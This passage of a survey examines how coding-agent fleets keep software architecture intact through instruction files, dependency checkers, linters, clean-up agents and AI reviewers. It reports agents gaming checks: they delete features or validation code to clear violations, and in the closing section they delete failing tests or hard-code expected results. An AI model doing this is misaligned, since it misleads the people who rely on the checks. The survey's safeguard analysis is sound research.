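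General advice about code quality can help. In the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, prompts against messy code lowered the erosion score, although the score still rose as the agents extended their programs. But an agent can't learn from such advice which of two reasonable designs the rest of the fleet has chosen.

A precise statement can still be false, as the library with 107 forbidden imports shows, and each extra statement adds tokens to every session that reads it. Information hiding suggests a way to limit those tokens. Only agents that change or call the billing code need its interface, so a fleet can keep the interface next to that code and reserve the instruction file for rules that affect every agent. Khatri tested a related arrangement, in which agents looked up topic files when they needed them. They did about as well on the tests as agents that loaded the whole instruction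 file every time.

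## Enforced rules, tests and routine clean-up

Agents do not always follow written rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared agents' work with individual instructions in instruction files. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. A fleet can enforce its rules with a program that checks every change and rejects those that break a rule.

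### Checking a dependency rule

In conformance checking, a program extracts the dependencies from the code, compares them with a stated rule and fails the build if they break it. The build is the automatic process that assembles and tests the software, and many teams refuse to merge a change that fails it.

At the small shop, the rule could be that no file in users may import from orders or billing. A file that uses code from another file normally names it in an import statement, so the checker can read these statements and list which module depends on which. If an agent imports a function from orders into users to show past purchases on the account page, the checker finds four dependencies:

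| Dependency | Intended | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders on billing | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Orders on users | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Billing on users | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Users on orders | No | Yes | Build fails |

The agent has to find another way, such as building the purchase list in orders, which may depend on users.

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan turned this kind of comparison into a method called reflexion models. A developer describes the modules, their expected dependencies, and which files belong to each module. A tool then reports where the code matches the description and where it differs. It reports expected dependencies that are missing as well as unexpected ones, so it would report a difference if billing stopped using users.

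Checkers overlook some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers found, on average, 77 percent of the dependencies in the test code.

### Why few human teams enforced their rules

Reflexion models prevent decay only if a team checks for violations regularly and removes them at once, and *An automatic architecture reconstruction and refactoring framework* (2014) notes that many projects don't do this consistently. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers, who seldom ran conformance checks, let alone automatic ones. In three industrial projects, architects had kinds of rules that the common tools could not check.

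Detecting violations did not ensure that developers fixed them. In the industrial study where more than half of the violations remained after four months, developers had a real-time version of reflexion models to show them the violations. In another study, the check ran in continuous integration, which builds and tests each change automatically, and the team could fix the violations before each release. The results probably differed because developers can postpone dealing with a report, while a failed build holds up their work. But the studies covered different companies and tools, and teams were not randomly assigned to either arrangement.

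Agents weaken some of the reasons for neglecting such checks. They can write a checker quickly, and repairing a violation doesn't take them away from work they would rather do.

### Enforced rules against written advice

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested whether automatic checks add anything to a written rule. A language model wrote an instruction file for each of 12 open-source Python projects, using only rules from the projects' documentation and configuration. Sharma's tool turned the files into 788 checks. Some blocked forbidden commands, some searched for forbidden code patterns, and 158 tested the code's structure, for example by searching a graph of the imports for forbidden ones.

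GPT-5.2 attempted 300 tasks in three setups: with the instruction file alone, with an AI reviewer that compared its work with the file, and with the checks. The reviewer and the checks could each ask for corrections up to five times. With the file alone, 67.0 percent of the changes broke no rule, compared with 88.3 percent with the checks. The violations that remained with the checks all concerned code patterns, not architecture. The checks did not reduce the number of tasks solved, which was 172 with them and 159 without.

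The same checks gave the agents feedback and graded their work, so the 88.3 percent partly measures whether an agent can satisfy a test whose result it has already seen. When people examined a sample of the violations the checks had found in the projects' existing code, about 17 percent were false alarms.

The 50.3 percent figure for the AI reviewer, which would mean that review made compliance worse, looks like an error. The paper reports 151 clean changes and 1.01 violations per change for this group, whether the checks or the AI reviewer assessed its work. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce identical results.

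In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) studied what agents do with a reported violation. Wynter prepared 25 pull requests for well-known projects and planted violations in them, such as a data module that imports a web page's code. Three Claude models tried to repair each pull request five times, first by reviewing the change themselves and then with a list of findings from a checker. Each finding gave the problem's location and the goal of the repair, but no solution. The table shows how many of 125 runs removed the violation, counting only those in which the code also compiled and kept its feature.

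| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings | Removed the feature, alone | Removed it, with findings only | Removed it, with findings and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The checker's findings helped most where agents could not infer the rule from the code. On architectural rules and similar project requirements, Fable 5.1, the largest model, repaired 13 of 45 cases without findings and all 45 with them. Without findings, agents often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it, which also removed the feature. Findings alone did not reliably stop this, so the checker also had to report deleted files.

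Even that check missed a problem in two Python pull requests, where some agents kept the file but removed the code that validated its input, because that code contained the forbidden import. At the shop, an agent could similarly make the build pass by removing the purchase list from the account page. A dependency check therefore needs to be paired with a test that the feature still works.

The checker found every violation, but Wynter's company sells the checker and the same team planted the violations. The agents working alone had few of the rules in writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of knowing it. Sharma's comparison separates them better because every agent in it had the rules.

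A smaller result suggests a risk in relying on checkers. One planted fault broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call, although it had repaired the fault every time when it worked alone.

### OpenAI's agent-written product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to combine these methods. From late August 2025, a team at OpenAI had Codex write an entire internal product, including its tests, documentation and tools. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

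The team first tried one large instruction file. It left less room in the context window for the task and the code, its rules went out of date, and no program could easily check whether it was still correct. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and known technical debt. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and linked to each other, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones and proposes corrections.

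The architecture is deliberately rigid. Every business area has the same layers (Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI), and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Functions that many areas share, such as login, enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters, which inspect code without running it, enforce these rules along with file size limits and naming conventions. Codex wrote the linters too.

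These linters' error messages include repair instructions, which go straight into the agent's context. For the shop, a message might read: "users/account.py imports orders. Users may not depend on other modules. Build the purchase list in orders." An agent that never opened the design documents still learns the relevant rule on breaking it, and sessions that don't break the rule use no tokens on it. Lopopolo writes that when documentation isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code.

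Linters alone did not keep the codebase tidy. Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. This took too much time as the output grew, so they wrote down mechanical principles, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now regularly scan for deviations, open small pull requests to fix them and update a quality grade for each part of the program. Most of the pull requests take under a minute to review and then merge automatically.

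This is one team's account of its own work, and its company sells the agent that did it. Lopopolo reports no counts of violations or faults, and the team did not build a second version without the linters or the clean-up, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Lopopolo also cautions that others should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and says the team does not know how the architecture will hold up over years.

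Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also objects in *Harness Engineering* that the team does not explain how it verified what the product does. Lopopolo does describe agents that start the application, reproduce a fault and record a video of the repair, but gives no figures on how often they get it right. Böckeler further doubts that the effort would be worthwhile for older programs, because running a checker on them for the first time may produce an unmanageable number of alerts.

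*Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), from Böckeler's company, Thoughtworks, describes combining dependency checkers with language models that judge and repair violations. Thoughtworks teams have found that the first scan can turn up a great many violations. An established project can avoid some of this difficulty by recording its existing violations as exceptions and failing the build only for new ones. Sharma's tool, for instance, can limit its checks to the code that a change touches. The old violations remain, but agents can't add more while the team fixes them.

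### What clean-up agents repair and break

OpenAI's background agents look for specific deviations, and an experiment suggests that being specific matters. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs, that is, improve their structure without changing what they do. The agent refactored each program once by its own judgment and once with reports from CodeScene, the tool behind the Code Health score. The reports listed problems such as oversized functions and complicated conditions. A refactoring counted as effective if it raised the score and passed the program's tests.

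| Language | Effective, own judgment | Effective, with reports | Passed the tests, own judgment | Passed the tests, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 17.6% | 42.8% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| Java | 33.6% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 68.6% |
| Python | 34.4% | 60.3% | 82.4% | 78.7% |

Left to its own judgment, the agent mostly made superficial changes. In Java, 41 percent of its edits renamed a variable. With the reports, 45 percent of its edits moved code out of a long function into a new one, compared with 6 percent without them, and it used three to five times as many tokens.

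In the newer experiment, the agent could not run the tests, and 18 to 40 percent of the programs it refactored failed them, but the tests kept passing when agents cleaned up code for Trivedi and Schmitt. The newer experiment used a small model and solutions to programming puzzles, so a current agent in a real repository would probably break less. An unattended clean-up agent still should not merge anything that the tests have not covered.

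The reports also led the agent to replace one problem with another. The functions it created had to pass data to each other, and the number of Java functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. A team that tells its clean-up agents to reduce one measure therefore needs to watch others. Only 12 of the 124 studies of tool feedback in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) measured a kind of quality that the feedback did not target.

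The benefit was largest for programs that were already in fairly good condition. Below a Code Health score of 4.9 to 7.1, depending on the language, the reports made an effective refactoring less likely, because the agent more often broke the program. This supports frequent small repairs over rare large ones. However, Borg also works for CodeScene, and the experiment used the same score to guide the agent and to evaluate its work. The programs were single files with no modules, so the experiment can't show whether clean-up agents slow architectural erosion.

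### An AI reviewer and two architectures

If people can't review every change, a fleet can have another agent do it. Cursor used a judge only to decide whether work should continue, but a reviewer that comments on structure can change the architecture. Sagenschneider (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*.

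Claude Opus 4.8 added or revised 60 business rules, one after another, in a program that registers pet owners, with a new session for each change. The program had two versions with different architectures. In the version built with the Spring framework, an agent can add each rule to the same function. In the version built with the OfficeFloor framework, a request passes through a chain of small functions, and each rule normally becomes a new function.

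Sagenschneider ran each version ten times under each of five conditions. In the first four, the agent got only the change request, a general instruction to write well-structured code, an automatic quality check that could require one round of refactoring, or the exact formula for a good structure. In the fifth, a second agent reviewed each change, and the first agent then acted on the review.

The finished programs had similar total complexity in every condition, varying by 7 to 20 percent depending on the measure, but its distribution changed. With only the change request, 34.4 percent of changes to the Spring version went into a single file, compared with 12.2 percent with the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure started at 10.6 percent and varied by only about one percentage point across the first four conditions. The AI reviewer raised it to 15.4 percent by getting the author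 to combine related functions.

Instructions could lead agents to spread out the Spring code because Spring lets them put a rule anywhere. The instructions had little effect on the OfficeFloor code, where a new rule already had its usual place. The reviewer could propose rearranging existing functions, which the instructions did not prompt agents to do.

It is unclear whether the reviewer's influence was harmful. Across all conditions, changes to the Spring version cost less and took less time, and a new agent that read the finished code could identify slightly more of its rules. In a fleet, reviewers could gradually move the architecture toward a design that nobody chose. Having the build enforce a rule about the intended structure would limit this drift.

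The review also did not protect existing features. During the last 12 changes, Sagenschneider recorded how often the program passed every test for every rule added so far. The agents never saw these tests.

| Condition | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Change request only | 26.7% | 32.5% |
| Plea for well-structured code | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Automatic quality check | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Formula for a good structure | 3.3% | 27.5% |
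| AI reviewer | 3.3% | 12.5% |

The newest rule worked in 98 to 100 percent of cases, so the failures came from agents breaking older rules. Similarly, inherited faults caused most of the failures in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Averages over ten runs are unreliable here because most runs passed either nearly everything or almost nothing. But no condition came close to keeping all the features working, and attention to structure seems to have hurt more often than it helped. A build that ran the old tests after each change would have exposed many of these faults immediately.

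Sagenschneider created and maintains OfficeFloor. The OfficeFloor agents also had a guide with instructions to write small functions, so part of that version's stability may come from the guide instead of the framework. Sagenschneider acknowledges this and plans to repeat the experiment with a different guide and a third framework.

### Rules that nobody has stated

An enforced rule covers only problems that someone anticipated and managed to express. Wynter ran nine free code-inspection tools without project-specific rules, and they found 8 of the 31 planted violations. GitHub Copilot's code review, also without project rules, did not significantly improve the agents' repair rate, presumably because it can't flag a dependency that nobody has told it is forbidden.

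A rule written in prose often can't be turned into an automated check. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating a dependency rule in instruction files, but could turn only 176 of them into checks. Some of the others named a part of the program that did not match any folder. A check can also miss what the rule's author meant. The checker reported 51 rules as already broken on the day developers wrote them, but people confirmed only 33 of them.

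At the shop, an import check can't catch the orders code reading billing's database tables directly. A team could add a check that searches for those tables' names outside the billing folder, but it could not write one to test whether a function belongs in billing.

Language models can judge questions like that, with less certainty. Sharma's tool gives such questions to a model and treats the answers as warnings that don't block a change. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, automatic checks and an AI judge both assessed whether agents' programs followed the same stated rules. Their verdicts were only weakly correlated (0.21). The researcher concludes that the two catch different violations, though this could also mean that one of them is often wrong.

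Ordinary tests check what a program does, so they can miss violations of its design. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) collected design rules from developers' discussions and scored agents' changes separately for passing the tests and for following these rules. According to Ghimire and Damian's summary, it found that passing tests is a poor guide to whether a change respects the design. Following the design doesn't ensure that a program works well either. In Dente and colleagues' experiment, agents mostly kept to the required structure, but their programs worked less well.

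### Where to spend human review

People have to check what rules and tests can't, and their time is limited. OpenAI's million lines of code came from 1,500 pull requests, an average of about 670 lines each. Each engineer handled 3.5 pull requests a day, or at least 2,300 lines, while also planning the work and improving the tools. Nobody can read that much code carefully every day. The team made human review optional and left most reviewing to agents. Lopopolo argues that when agents work so fast, correcting a mistake wastes less time than waiting for approval.

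That argument is reasonable for a misnamed variable, which an agent can correct the next day. It is much weaker for modules like billing, where mistakes are expensive, or for a new database that other sessions will build on.

The rules and tests also need protection. Wynter cites reports of agents that deleted failing tests or wrote the expected results into the code, and made the rule files read-only in the experiment. Fleet operators can do the same and require a person to approve any change to a rule, its list of exceptions or an existing test. Such changes should be few compared with the fleet's total output, and each one affects every later session.
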